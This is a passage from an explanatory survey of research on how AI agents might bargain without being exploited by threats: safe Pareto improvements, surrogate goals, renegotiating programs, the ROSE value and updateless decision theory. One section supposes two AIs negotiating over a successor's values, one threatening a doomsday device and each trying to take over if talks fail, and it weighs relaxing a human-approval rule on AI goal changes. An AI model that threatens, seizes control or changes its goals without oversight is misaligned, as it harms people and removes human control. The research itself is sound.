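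Kokotajlo and DiGiovanni largely agreed that an agent that never gives in can't be exploited by threats, because the threatener gains nothing. They also agreed that it may still suffer badly if other agents have committed to punishing anyone who refuses. DiGiovanni added that those other agents needn't be stupid, since the commitment may have looked worthwhile when they made it if they expected most others to give in. He thinks such commitments will probably be rare.

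### Losing less when bargaining fails

If some bargains will fail whatever rule the agents follow, the agents can still try to limit the damage. A safe Pareto improvement (SPI) is a change in how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. In the main examples, the agents keep their original demands but replace the outcome of failed bargaining with a less harmful one. Two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting the territory as it would have had of winning the war. Single combat between champions is a historical precedent.

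The idea began with surrogate goals. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed these in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a blog post the next year. An agent gives its successor an extra goal that the agent itself doesn't care about, such as preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of an exact size. A blackmailer can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening something the agent values. If the successor refuses and the blackmailer carries out the threat, the only result is a platinum sphere. For this to work, the successor must give in to the new threats as often as it would have to the old ones. The new threat must also be slightly easier for the blackmailer to carry out, so that he prefers it.

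Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) formalized the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. In their setting, people appoint representatives to play a game for them. The people can agree to tell their representatives to consider only some of the strategies and to value outcomes differently than the people do.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, give an example that uses the Chicken payoffs above. Column has a third option, to concede, which gives Row 8 and Column 0 whatever Row does. Column would never choose it alone, because swerving always pays more. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will secretly write "dare" or "swerve" on a slip of paper, and the slips will determine what they actually do:

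- **Both write "dare".** They draw lots, with a 5/12 chance that they really crash and a 7/12 chance that both swerve.
- **Only Row writes "dare".** Row dares, Column concedes, and Row pays Column 3 out of the 8.
- **Only Column writes "dare".** Column concedes, and Row pays Column 5.
- **Both write "swerve".** Column concedes, and Row pays Column 4.

The average payoffs are:

| | Column writes "dare" | Column writes "swerve" |
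|---|---|---|
| **Row writes "dare"** | −2, −2 | 5, 3 |
| **Row writes "swerve"** | 3, 5 | 4, 4 |

Every payoff has moved halfway from its old value to 5. This halves the differences between a player's payoffs, so the choice is the same. Writing "dare" is better if the other player has less than a 1/6 chance of writing it, as with real daring. Players who would have crashed still both write "dare", but each loses 2 instead of 9.

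The players don't have to agree about what would have happened without the agreement. If two drivers each expect the other to swerve, both expect to get 5, and neither will accept a deal that gives each of them 3. But they can both accept the slips, because nobody does worse under any combination of choices. The argument relies on the plausible assumption that people play two games with the same structure in the same way, which Sauerberg and Oesterheld don't derive.

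They also describe a method that works without an option to concede. In ordinary Chicken, every outcome except the crash gives the players a total of 6. The players sell an outsider a contract that pays 24 if they both write "dare" on their slips. If they do, they both swerve and pay the outsider, which leaves each with −9, the same as in a crash. Writing "dare" is therefore as risky as before, but nobody crashes, and the players keep what the outsider paid for the contract. If the outsider expects each of them to write "dare" with probability 1/6, the contract is worth 24/36, or 2/3. The price must stay secret until after the game, because it would reveal how the outsider expects them to play.

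### Why an agent might refuse

Making a crash milder can leave both drivers worse off if it makes them drive more recklessly. Suppose that a crash gave each driver -2, but the other payoffs stayed at 5, 3 and 1. Daring would then be better whenever the other driver's chance of daring was below 2/5, instead of 1/6. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, they would crash 16% of the time instead of about 3%. Each would get 2.2 on average, compared with 2.67 when crashes were deadlier. The slips of paper avoid this by raising the other payoffs too, but real agents might still change their demands once they know that failure will be less harmful.

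DiGiovanni lists three reasons why an agent might refuse to take part in an SPI:

1. The other side might take part and, knowing that failure is now less costly, demand more.
2. The other side might stay out and bargain harder against anyone willing to take part.
3. The two sides might insist on different SPIs, which would give them a new bargaining problem in place of the old one.

DiGiovanni had found the same difficulty in 2023 with Yudkowsky's lists of increasingly unfair offers. In his example, an AI with human values, "Friendly", faces a misaligned one, "Clippy", which is confident that Friendly will back down. Clippy refuses to use the lists because, if it agreed, Friendly would know that they would avoid the worst kind of conflict and might demand more. Friendly could promise to demand no more than it would have if Clippy had refused, but it would have to prove what it would have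 demanded in a situation that didn't occur.

The 2026 agenda turns this promise into a condition called participation independence, which an agent satisfies if it demands the same as it would have if the other side hadn't taken part. A second condition, foreknowledge independence, requires the agent to demand the same as it would have if it had known beforehand that the other side wouldn't take part. An agent might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, but only 50% if it knows beforehand that the other side will stay out. That agent satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. DiGiovanni considers it an open question whether agents need to satisfy both.

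Choosing between SPIs may also get harder as more become available. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several kinds on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 for each size from three to nine actions per player. When players could write on slips and pay each other, SPIs existed far more often than under earlier methods and brought the players larger gains. But payments made it harder to choose one SPI, because the players could divide the gains in many ways.

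### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, asked when players in a program game would choose an SPI for their own benefit. The players needn't be in equilibrium, and each may be badly wrong about which program the other will submit.

In one example, two people ask AI assistants to arrange a meeting. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants don't agree on a slot, both people get nothing. Each person may expect the other's assistant to give way to firm resistance. If both then tell their own assistants to always insist on their preferred slot, they never meet.

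A renegotiating program adds a second stage to such a default program:

1. Check whether the other program can renegotiate. If it can't, follow the default.
2. Otherwise, work out what the two default programs would do.
3. If that result is inefficient, announce a set of outcomes that are better for both sides and that this program would accept.
4. If the two sets overlap, take the best shared outcome, using an agreed rule to choose among several. If they don't overlap, keep the default result.

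Announcing a set of outcomes helps the assistants choose between SPIs. The first assistant can accept slot 1 and every outcome that is no better than slot 1 for either person, including slot 3. If the second assistant does the same with slot 2, they meet in slot 3. If the second assistant is also willing to accept slot 1, the first person still gets their favorite slot.

DiGiovanni and colleagues' main theorem concerns each player's payoff in the efficient outcome that player likes least, which is 1 for each person here. Given certain beliefs, no player expects to lose by adding fallback offers that would bring both sides up to at least this payoff. If both players add them, both are guaranteed at least this payoff. The first assistant's added offers never raise the second person's payoff above 1, which the second person could have had by agreeing to slot 1, so the offers don't reward holding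 out. The same reasoning doesn't support more generous offers, and the guarantee can't be improved in general.

The set of outcomes an assistant accepts has to depend on the other program. If the assistant offered slot 3 to every program, the agreed rule might select slot 3 even when the other program would also have accepted something better for the first person.

The theorem also assumes each player is certain that the others won't punish a program for being able to renegotiate, and that they will respond to its additional offers only by adding some of the same outcomes to their own sets. The argument for these beliefs is that nobody has anything to gain by behaving otherwise. That is reasonable, but an agent that has already committed itself to punishing renegotiators would still do so.

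In Chicken, the guarantee would turn a crash into a payoff of 1 for each driver. A driver who counted on this would lose nothing by daring, since they would get 5 instead of 3 if the other swerved, and 1 either way if the other dared. If both drivers reasoned like this, each would get 1 instead of the 3 they would have got if both had swerved.

DiGiovanni acknowledged a problem of this kind in the 2026 agenda. The published program makes its fallback offer to any opponent that can renegotiate, so an opponent has little to lose by demanding more. He expected that attaching conditions to the offer would solve this but had not yet confirmed it formally.

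### The 2026 research agenda

The agenda sets out work at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies worst-case risks from advanced AI. DiGiovanni thinks advanced AIs will probably use SPIs without help, but he worries that the AIs or their overseers might accidentally make this impossible before anyone has thought about it.

In one of his examples, two AIs are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. The first demands a 50% share. The second demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if the first refuses. With an SPI, both make the same demands, but if they fail to agree, each tries to take over without using such a device. If the second AI has already bound itself to use the device whatever happens, they can no longer use the SPI.

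A sensible safety rule that forbids an AI from changing its goals without human approval could also do harm. If a war between AIs killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals that applies only if the AI can't reach any humans.

Under the agenda, researchers will test whether current AI models recommend commitments that rule out SPIs, or make clear mistakes when reasoning about them. They will also study under what conditions each agent would choose to take part. Finally, they will prepare to hand some of the research to AI assistants, although DiGiovanni had found the models available in April mostly poor at conceptual work on SPIs.

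The theoretical part is meant to relax the assumptions of the 2024 theorem. The theorem covers agents that commit independently, but in a commitment race one agent may announce its commitment first to influence the other. The theorem also requires agents to verify exactly how another program would have behaved in other circumstances. Surrogate goals might avoid this requirement, because others may need to verify only that the goal has changed. But an agent might have to adopt them before making any other commitments. If it set its demands knowing that any threats would target something it didn't care about, it would have little reason to keep those demands moderate.

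Few people work on these questions. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* says "very limited capacity" has held back progress on the agenda. The organization planned a four-week online course for August 2026 to train more researchers.

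## Bargaining solutions that resist threats, 2022 onwards

Safe Pareto improvements don't require the agents to agree on what is fair, as DiGiovanni points out in the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*. But Yudkowsky's rule for refusing unfair offers requires a fair division, which he assumed without deriving. In 2022, the LessWrong contributor Diffractor tried to derive one in a series of posts called *Unifying Bargaining*. Diffractor wanted a division that stands out mathematically, so that even aliens would probably discover it. The posts avoid calling it "fair" because that word brings in human concerns, such as who wants something more.

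A small game is enough to compare the proposals. Only Bob can act, but Alice can pay him. If he does nothing, both get $0. If he helps, Alice gets $10 at no cost to him.

### Three older solutions

John Nash's bargaining solution of 1950 starts from a fallback outcome that gives the players *d*₁ and *d*₂. Among the outcomes that are at least this good for both, it selects the one with the highest value of

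(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the players' utilities. Suppose that doing nothing is the fallback and Alice pays Bob *t* dollars for his help. The product is then (10 − *t*) × *t*, which is highest when *t* is 5, so each gets $5.

Nash proved that the Nash bargaining solution is the only rule with four properties: it always selects a point on the Pareto frontier, it treats the players symmetrically, its choice doesn't depend on how anyone scales their utilities, and its choice doesn't change when options the players wouldn't have chosen are removed. Diffractor finds the last property strange, because a player could have offered to give up some very one-sided options in return for a concession. A commenter defended it, saying that it makes the result depend less on which options someone happened to list.

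The Shapley value divides what a whole group produces. Let *v*(*S*) be the amount that the members of a group *S* can produce together, and let *n* be the number of players. Player *i* gets

Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* and *i*) − *v*(*S*)],

where the sum runs over every group *S* that doesn't include *i*, and |*S*| is the size of the group. This is the average amount that player *i* adds on arrival if the players join one at a time in random order. Whichever of Alice and Bob arrives second adds $10, so each gets $5. If Carol could also help, and one helper were enough, Alice would add $10 unless she arrived first. She would get $6.67 on average, and Bob and Carol would get $1.67 each.

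Both formulas need something that the rules of a game may not supply. Nash's needs a fallback outcome. Shapley's needs to know what each group can produce, which may depend on what everyone else does to it. Adam and Ehud Kalai's CoCo value, short for "cooperative–competitive", works these out from the game itself. As *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) explains, any two-player game splits in exactly one way into a cooperative game, where both players get the same payoff, and a competitive one, where one player's gain is the other's loss. If *A* and *B* are Alice's and Bob's payoffs in dollars, the value is:

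- **Alice:** max (*A* + *B*)/2 + *c*
- **Bob:** max (*A* + *B*)/2 − *c*

Here *c* is the most that Alice can guarantee herself in the competitive game, where her payoff is (*A* − *B*)/2 and Bob tries to minimize it. The players actually do whatever gives them the highest total, and then one pays the other to reach these amounts.

### Paid for a harm that never happens

Now give Bob a third option, to harm Alice by $10 at no cost to himself.

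| Bob's action | Alice, Bob | Cooperative payoff to each | Competitive payoff to Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nothing** | $0, $0 | $0 | $0 |
| **Help** | $10, $0 | $5 | $5 |
| **Harm** | −$10, $0 | −$5 | −$5 |

Without the harm option, the best cooperative payoff is $5. In the competitive game, Bob does nothing and Alice gets $0. The CoCo value therefore gives each of them $5, so Bob helps and Alice pays him $5.

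With the harm option, Bob's best action in the competitive game is to harm Alice, which gives her −$5 and him $5. The value becomes $0 for Alice and $10 for Bob. He still helps her and never harms her, but she now pays him the whole $10. If he could harm her by $30, she would have to pay him $20 and end up $10 worse off than if she had never met him. Every extra dollar of harm he can do brings him another 50 cents. Players who expect to bargain by this rule therefore have a reason to find ever worse ways to hurt one another.

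Nash's formula has the same weakness once players can choose their fallbacks. If Bob's fallback is to harm Alice, the product becomes (20 − *t*) × *t*, and she again pays him $10. In 1963, the economist John Harsanyi extended Nash's solution by letting players choose fallbacks that improve their bargaining position. Diffractor later arrived at the same extension independently, by generalizing the CoCo value to games without money. Economists are still working on the connection. According to *A coco theory for cooperative bargaining* (2025), the Nash solution is the only rule that respects changes of scale and satisfies a condition modeled on the Kalais' decomposition.

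One reader of the series saw nothing wrong with a solution based on threats. He thought the threats seem ugly because people care about one another and already live under agreements that rule them out, and that neither fact shows the solution is mistaken. Diffractor thought it would be a terrible idea to adopt a rule that rewards people for developing threats.

### Which assumption to give up

The Kalais showed that the CoCo value is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, so any replacement must break at least one of them. In *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, Diffractor blames the condition that gaining an extra option never hurts a player. The game of Chicken shows why a sensible rule might break it. If one driver's car was built without a steering wheel, the other driver will swerve. Once the car has a wheel, the other driver can reasonably ask the first to swerve some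 of the time, so the extra option hurts the first driver. Similarly, Alice might pay a lot to avoid a harm that Bob couldn't help causing, but this doesn't mean she should pay when he could choose not to cause it.

Diffractor's first replacement keeps the equal split but changes the fallback to a correlated equilibrium. A correlated equilibrium is a plan, possibly based on a shared random signal, that no player would want to depart from alone, so it excludes any threat that the player making the threat would rather not carry out.

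Unfortunately, a game can have many such equilibria, as Bob's does. Each of his three actions gives him $0, so he has no reason to switch from one to another. Alice keeps all $10 if the fallback is that he helps her, they get $5 each if the fallback is that he does nothing, and Bob gets all $10 if the fallback is that he harms her. If harming her cost him a cent, that would rule out only the harmful fallback. With more than two players, it is also unclear what a group could get by itself, because this depends on whether the outsiders cooperate or fight among themselves.

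A commenter argued that logical decision theory doesn't support this change. The argument for the change is that Bob wouldn't want to carry out his threat once the talks had failed. But a UDT or FDT agent chooses its policy in advance, and carrying out threats may be the most profitable policy. This is a strong objection to dismissing such threats as bluffs, though it doesn't justify the CoCo value, because Alice can use the same reasoning to adopt a policy of refusing to pay.

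### The ROSE value

Diffractor then listed ten properties that a better rule might have, knowing that no rule could have all of them. The proposal that followed, the ROSE value, has most of them:

| Property | Meaning | ROSE value |
|---|---|---|
| Two-player reduction | A group's value depends only on the two-player game between it and everyone else | No |
| Shift invariance | A gift of $100 before the game leaves a player exactly $100 richer | Yes |
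| Pareto optimality | The players waste nothing | Yes |
| Continuity | Tiny changes in payoffs have only tiny effects | Yes |
| Redundancy invariance | Adding an action that only duplicates or mixes existing ones has no effect | Yes |
| Threat resistance | Giving players free buttons that destroy utility has no effect | Yes |
| Payoff dominance | If one player's payoff is always higher than another's, so is the final result | Not proved |
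| Maximin dominance | Players get at least what they can guarantee by themselves | Yes |
| Sub-max | Players get no more than their highest possible payoff before payments | Yes |
| Action monotonicity | Gaining an action never hurts | Only for a player who moves first |

When Bob is the only one who can act, the ROSE value is simple:

- **Bob:** max *B*
- **Alice:** max (*A* + *B*) − max *B*

Bob gets the most he could get by doing what he prefers, and Alice gets the rest. In the example, Bob's payoff is $0 whatever he does, so he gets $0 and Alice gets $10. (In practice, she would pay him a cent to give him a reason to help.) The option to harm doesn't change either amount.

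Diffractor proved that this is the only possible result if a rule has five of the properties: maximin dominance, threat resistance, redundancy invariance, Pareto optimality and, for Bob, action monotonicity. Applied to the example, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that Bob can only help. Alice can keep $10 by refusing to pay him, and Bob can keep $0 by paying her nothing. Maximin dominance therefore requires $10 for Alice and $0 for Bob.
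2. Give Bob a free button that destroys as much of Alice's money as he likes. By threat resistance, the result stays the same.
3. Now let him also do nothing or harm her. He could already get the same results by helping her and then destroying $10 or $20. By redundancy invariance, the result again stays the same.
4. Take the button away. Bob has lost an option, so by action monotonicity he gets no more than $0. He can still guarantee himself $0, so he gets exactly that. By Pareto optimality, Alice gets the remaining $10.

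Bob now has only his three original actions. In other games, the action with the highest total may not directly give the players their ROSE payoffs. The general proof therefore starts by adding an imaginary button that gives them those payoffs, and removes it in the last step.

Letting Bob do whatever he likes best as the fallback and splitting any further gains equally would break continuity, because a two-cent change in Bob's payoff from helping could cost Alice about $5. If helping cost Bob a cent, his fallback would be to do nothing, and each player would get about $5. If helping earned him a cent, he would do it anyway, and Alice would keep the whole $10.

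### When both players can act

If both players can act, much depends on who commits first. Alice may choose an action by predicting Bob's reply, so Bob has a reason to choose a policy of replies to influence her. Alice can then choose how to respond to each policy Bob might choose, and so on without end. Diffractor thinks that after the first step, each player's best strategy tends to become "I'll hurt you as badly as I can unless you give in", which is how commitment races start.

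The ROSE value stops at the first step and chooses at random who leads. In an initiative game, the leader picks a move on the assumption that the follower will maximize their own payoff. The leader can also pay the follower to reply in the way that produces the highest total, and has to pay only enough to match the follower's best alternative. This gives player 1 a surplus of

*S*₁ = max over player 1's moves of [max (*U*₁ + *U*₂) − max *U*₂],

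where player 2's reply determines the two inner maxima, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the payoffs. *S*₂ is the same with the players exchanged. The follower guarantees the leader this amount, proposes the joint plan with the highest possible total, *T*, and keeps everything else. Averaged over the two orders, player 1 gets *T*/2 + (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2 and player 2 gets *T*/2 − (*S*₁ − *S*₂)/2. The name stands for "random-order surplus extraction".

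The Kalais' own example shows how this works:

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays up** | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| **Row plays down** | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The highest total is 680, from down and left.

- **Row leads.** Row plays down. Column would reply with right and get 100, so Row pays Column enough to play left and still get 100. Row keeps 580.
- **Column leads.** Column plays right. Row would reply with down and get 300, so Column pays Row 60 to play up instead. Column keeps 140. The players then agree on down and left, which leaves 540 for Row.

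ROSE gives Row 560 and Column 120 on average, while the CoCo value gives them 440 and 240. Neither player has made a threat in this game, yet switching from CoCo to ROSE halves Column's share. The switch therefore does more than remove the rewards for threats.

A leader gains nothing from a free button that burns the follower's money, because it reduces the total and the follower's best alternative by the same amount. The leader can extract the difference between the two, which stays the same.

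Diffractor noticed that the same numbers come from a version of Yudkowsky's method, in which you prevent an opponent from getting more than you think is fair. Suppose each player thinks the game in which they lead is the fair one. Row then thinks Column deserves 100, and Column thinks Row deserves 540. If each prevents the other from getting more than this, Row gets 540 and Column gets 100, as they would under Armstrong's rule. This wastes 40 of the 680. If they recover the 40 and split it equally, they get 560 and 120, which is the ROSE value.

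Despite the resemblance, the method is still vulnerable to self-serving claims. If Row insisted that Column deserved only 80, they would start from 540 and 80 and split the remaining 60, so Row would get 570. The ROSE value avoids this only because its formula fixes what each player can claim. An agent that uses the ROSE value as its fair point would still need something like Yudkowsky's refusals when it meets an agent with a different fair point.

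### More than two players

Diffractor first extended the method by treating any two opposing groups as two large players and dividing the results with the Shapley formula. This can give a player less than they could get alone. In Diffractor's example, several people share a house with a bomb, which will destroy the house unless someone puts a dollar into it. The bomb counts as a player that gets −$1 if it doesn't explode and $0 if it does. The formula gives the bomb only slightly more than −$1, because nearly any group that includes it has to bear the cost. The bomb does better by exploding, so it has no reason to accept this division.

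The final version instead puts all the players in a random order. Number them from 1, who leads, to *n*. Let *V*(*a*:*b*) be the amount that players *a* to *b* can get as a group, given the moves of everyone before player *b*:

- If *b* is the last player, *V*(*a*:*b*) is the highest total payoff for the group that player *b*'s move can produce.
- Otherwise, player *b* chooses the move with the highest value of *V*(*a*:*b*+1) − *V*(*b*+1:*b*+1). This is what the group would get with the next player's help, minus what that player could get by acting independently.

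Player *b* receives the highest possible *V*(1:*b*) minus the highest possible *V*(1:*b*−1), which is the amount that *b* adds to the group of earlier players. A player's ROSE value is the average of this amount over all orders. Every player now gets at least what they can guarantee alone. The bomb therefore gets at least $0 and, by the sub-max property, no more than that, so the others put in the dollar. The calculation becomes very long with more players, and Diffractor left open whether it can be done efficiently.

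All these formulas assume that players can pay each other. When they can't, Diffractor uses the slope of the Pareto frontier as an exchange rate. If Bob loses three units of utility for each unit Alice gains in a small move along the frontier, one of her units counts as three of his. A ROSE point is a point on the frontier where the formula, calculated at the local exchange rate, gives the players exactly the utilities they have at that point.

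In a pure bargaining problem, where nothing happens unless both players agree, this leads to a close relative of Nash's solution. Let *w*₁ and *w*₂ be the local exchange rates, and let *m*₁ and *m*₂ be the most each player could get without leaving the other below the fallback. The conditions are:

- **Nash:** *w*₁(*u*₁ − *d*₁) = *w*₂(*u*₂ − *d*₂)
- **ROSE:** *w*₁(*m*₁ − *u*₁) = *w*₂(*m*₂ − *u*₂)

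A ROSE point equalizes what the players give up from their best possible results, while Nash's solution equalizes what they gain over the fallback. The fallback affects a ROSE point only if it limits what a player can demand.

Suppose that two players can choose (0, 10), (7, 7), (10, 0) or a lottery between these, with a fallback of (0, 0). Both conditions hold at (7, 7). If player 1's fallback drops to −100, Nash's solution moves to (0, 10), because player 1 has become desperate for a deal. However, (7, 7) still meets the ROSE condition.

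A ROSE point is also never worse for either player than tossing a coin to decide who chooses. Diffractor suggests this comparison as a simple test for real bargains, provided the loser of the toss may walk away. Salamanca's *Conditional Random Dictatorship and the Value of a Bayesian Cooperative Game* builds a bargaining theory on the same kind of coin toss for players with private information, which Diffractor had listed among the problems the ROSE value didn't yet cover.

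### The baker who has already baked

A commenter objected that the ROSE value would ruin an honest baker. Once Bob has baked a loaf, his costs are sunk, and he can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Under the rule, she therefore pays him one cent. If the loaf is worth $10 to her, this is the same game as the one in which Bob can help or do nothing.

The commenter also suggested a reply. Bob can call Alice before he bakes and tell her that the ingredients cost $1. If she knows she will want the bread, she can commit to paying $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want it, she can commit to paying $2.02 when she does. In both cases, his average profit is still only one cent, however much she values the bread.

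This result comes from the third step in the proof of the ROSE value, which counts doing nothing as helping Alice and then destroying her $10. That step treats a baker who withholds a loaf the same as a man who threatens to burn one. A threat, unlike an offer, leaves someone who refuses it worse off than if the two parties had never met, but none of the five properties refers to that comparison. Anyone who thinks Bob deserves $5 can reject threat resistance in this strong form and still object to paying him for the harm option.

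The result also depends on how the sale is modeled. Diffractor says that if a seller values an item at $5 and a buyer values it at $13, the ROSE price is $9, which splits the gain equally. This treats the sale as a bargaining problem, in which nothing happens until both accept a price, so the seller can refuse a low offer. If the seller can only hand over the item or keep it, and the buyer then decides what to pay, the formula gives a price of $5 and the seller gains nothing.

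### Threats with conditions attached

The ROSE value resists only threats that do the same damage whatever the victim does. If Bob's help is worth $10 to Alice and costs him $4, the rule gives Alice $6 and Bob $0, because she pays him just enough to cover his cost. If Alice also has a device that will cost Bob $4 unless he helps, she switches it on when she leads. Bob then loses $4 whether he helps or not, so she doesn't have to pay him and gets the full $10. When Bob leads, he still gets $0 and she gets $6. On average, Alice gets $8 and Bob loses $2, so the threat earns her an extra $2.

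A device that would cost Bob $1,000 would earn Alice no more, because he can always avoid it by spending $4 on helping. Under the CoCo value, Alice's reward for having the harm option grew without limit as the harm got worse, but here she can gain only as much as she can make Bob give up. If both players develop many such threats, Diffractor expects the result to approach a coin toss over who gets everything they want.

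It isn't obvious that a rule should ignore all conditional threats. Another commenter imagined a thief who could break into his house and steal his gold. The commenter could defend the gold, which would make stealing much worse for the thief. That is a conditional threat too, but a rule that told the thief to ignore it would be absurd. A promise to pay someone to act a certain way has a similar structure, since it also makes the other actions less attractive by comparison.

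Diffractor said in a comment on the work that a new rule seemed to solve the problem, but later added that it didn't. The same note mentions another rule that provably resists conditional threats but still needed a lot of work, and Diffractor doesn't appear to have published it. Diffractor's next series, *UDT1.01* (2024), is about updateless decision theory for agents with limited computing power. In *Looking for intuitions to extend bargaining notions*, another forum member sketched two variants of the ROSE value but developed neither. One averages over sequences in which players can move more than once, and the other assumes that some utility is lost in every transfer.

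### Too many points and too little derivation

Without money, a game can have several ROSE points. The bargaining problem with the options (0, 10), (7, 7) and (10, 0) has three: (7, 7), about (5, 7.9) and about (7.9, 5). The players will prefer different points, so they have a new bargaining problem over which one to choose.

Diffractor proposes that the players bargain again over which ROSE point to choose. Each player can expect at least the payoff from their worst ROSE point, so these payoffs become the new fallback. In this example, the new fallback is (5, 5), and the amount in dispute for each player falls from about 2.9 to 0.8, then to 0.2 after another round, as the ROSE points converge on (7, 7). Diffractor expects the points to converge in general but hasn't proved it. A commenter asked what would stop a stubborn player from threatening to wreck everything over the small amount still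 in dispute. Diffractor replied that the others could at least make sure the player didn't gain from the threat. It is also uncertain whether every game without money has a ROSE point, because the sub-max property violates a condition of Diffractor's general existence theorem.

The larger gap is that nobody has shown why agents would arrive at the ROSE value. Economists have shown this for older solutions. Hart and Mas-Colell's *Bargaining and Value* (1996) describes a procedure in which self-interested players reach the Shapley value when they can transfer utility, and the Nash solution in pure bargaining problems. Diffractor asked whether the ROSE value could follow from more basic assumptions about agents, but left the question open.

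One reader doubted that the ROSE value had much to do with decision theory. The reader saw it as a norm that people could adopt because it creates few bad incentives, or as a solution that strangers might independently settle on because of its mathematical properties. Both uses depend on other agents choosing the same rule.

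## Updateless agents that bargain among their own hypotheses, 2022 to 2026

The bargaining rules described so far take each player's goals and beliefs as given. But an updateless agent chooses its policy using its prior, the beliefs it starts with, and keeps relying on that prior even after it learns more. If the prior is bad, the agent may mistakenly commit itself against other agents before it meets them. In November 2025, Demski proposed that an updateless agent should apply the Nash bargaining solution to the hypotheses in its own prior.

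### A prior that is never outgrown

MacAskill raised a simple form of the worry in an exchange with Demski. Someone used to think she would prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. Judged by her prior, avocado is still the better choice. This example doesn't quite work against UDT, because UDT compares whole policies, and even judged by her prior, "taste both, then eat the one I like better" beats "always eat avocado". Dai's AI learned the colors of the balls in the urn in the same way.

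*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), an essay by Demski, gives a harder case. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to be on Earth or in Lizard World. The lizards greatly reward anyone whose policy is to act as an updating agent would, which includes refusing to pay in a counterfactual mugging. On Earth, with the usual stakes of $100 and $10,000, a policy of paying is worth $4,950 more on average than refusing. If the lizards' reward is larger than that, a UDT agent refuses, and it keeps refusing on Earth however much evidence it gathers that it isn't in Lizard World.

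If Lizard World had a prior probability of only 1%, the reward would have to be above $490,000. But an agent needs a broad prior to learn about unfamiliar worlds, and a broad prior includes many strange possibilities, some with enormous rewards.

One commenter replied that ordinary Bayesian agents have the same problem, since they might believe in a god who rewards people after death for never eating apples. Demski agreed but thought UDT was worse off. An updating agent can drop a hypothesis that its observations contradict, while a UDT agent can't drop Lizard World just because it finds itself on Earth. Another commenter suggested that for every world that rewards some behavior, another might punish it. Demski admitted overstating the problem, but he didn't expect all these influences to cancel out.

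### Soto's trade-off

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness with Demski, argued in 2024 that no general rule can remove the difficulty. An agent that lets its action depend on a fact can respond to that fact, but others who foresee the response can exploit the agent. In Chicken, a driver who responds to the other's move gives the other a reason to drive straight, while a driver who ignores that move risks a crash.

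Soto argued that an agent cannot avoid relying on its prior by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to act on. If it looks at the facts to make this decision, its behavior already depends on them, and if it decides without looking, it is simply being updateless. Its prior must therefore determine which facts are safe to use, and agents with different priors will disagree about which facts those are.

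Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see updatelessness as a refusal to learn. An updateless agent learns by reacting to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it should never need to stay ignorant. Soto accepted this description but argued that the past self has to decide in advance how to react, and may get it wrong.

They also disagreed about whether greater intelligence would help. Soto compared coordination to playing Go against a copy of yourself. A stronger player finds it easier to beat a human but no easier to beat its copy. Smarter agents may likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share. He thought it less than 50% likely that most superintelligences would settle on the same degree of updatelessness and coordinate easily.

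One commenter proposed that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Thinking harder would then never put an agent at a disadvantage by its own standards. The commenter accepted that such an agent would refuse to pay in a counterfactual mugging based on a digit of pi. Soto doubted that every other agent would give up the possible advantages of being updateless about logic. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI researcher, took a position similar to the commenter's in her December 2025 review of *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*. She thinks agents should rely on their priors about physics but learn about logic.

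### Open-minded updatelessness

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, had already studied one source of bad priors, an agent's failure to think of some possibility. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps its original plan when it discovers such a possibility. An open-minded one asks what prior it should have started with if it had been aware of the possibility. It then switches to the policy that is best under that revised prior, among those that fit what it has already done. This differs from ordinary updating because the agent doesn't use its observations as evidence to adjust the revised prior.

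In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who foresees her policy and moves first. She gets 0 if she dares and he swerves, −1 if he dares and she swerves, and −10 if they crash. Alice's policy is always to dare, because a normal predictor will foresee this and swerve. But the predictor dares, and she considers for the first time that he might be "crazy", meaning he dares whatever her policy is. Let *p* be the probability she now thinks she should have given this possibility at the start.

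- **Always dare:** the normal predictor swerves and the crazy one crashes into her, so the expected payoff is −10*p*.
- **Swerve if he dares:** both predictors dare, so she gets −1.

She therefore swerves if *p* is above 1/10. If she thinks the two kinds of predictor should have started out equally likely, she swerves. She is still updateless if she thinks crazy ones should have had a 5% chance, but with that prior she dares and crashes, even though only a crazy predictor would have dared against that policy.

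A normal predictor can exploit this open-mindedness. If he knows that daring will make Alice think of crazy predictors and swerve, he dares, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues show that an agent can't always both follow the policy that is best under its revised prior and avoid this exploitation. They define two versions of open-mindedness, one for each requirement, and prefer the one that follows the revised prior.

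A reader of *Open-minded updatelessness* objected that an agent gives up value whenever it can revoke a commitment. The post's defense, given in the comments, is that the agent loses no expected value as judged by the prior it now thinks it should have had. That is true, but it does not protect the agent from an opponent who can choose what the agent becomes aware of. The theory also needs a separate account of how to set the revised prior.

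### Paying Omega every week

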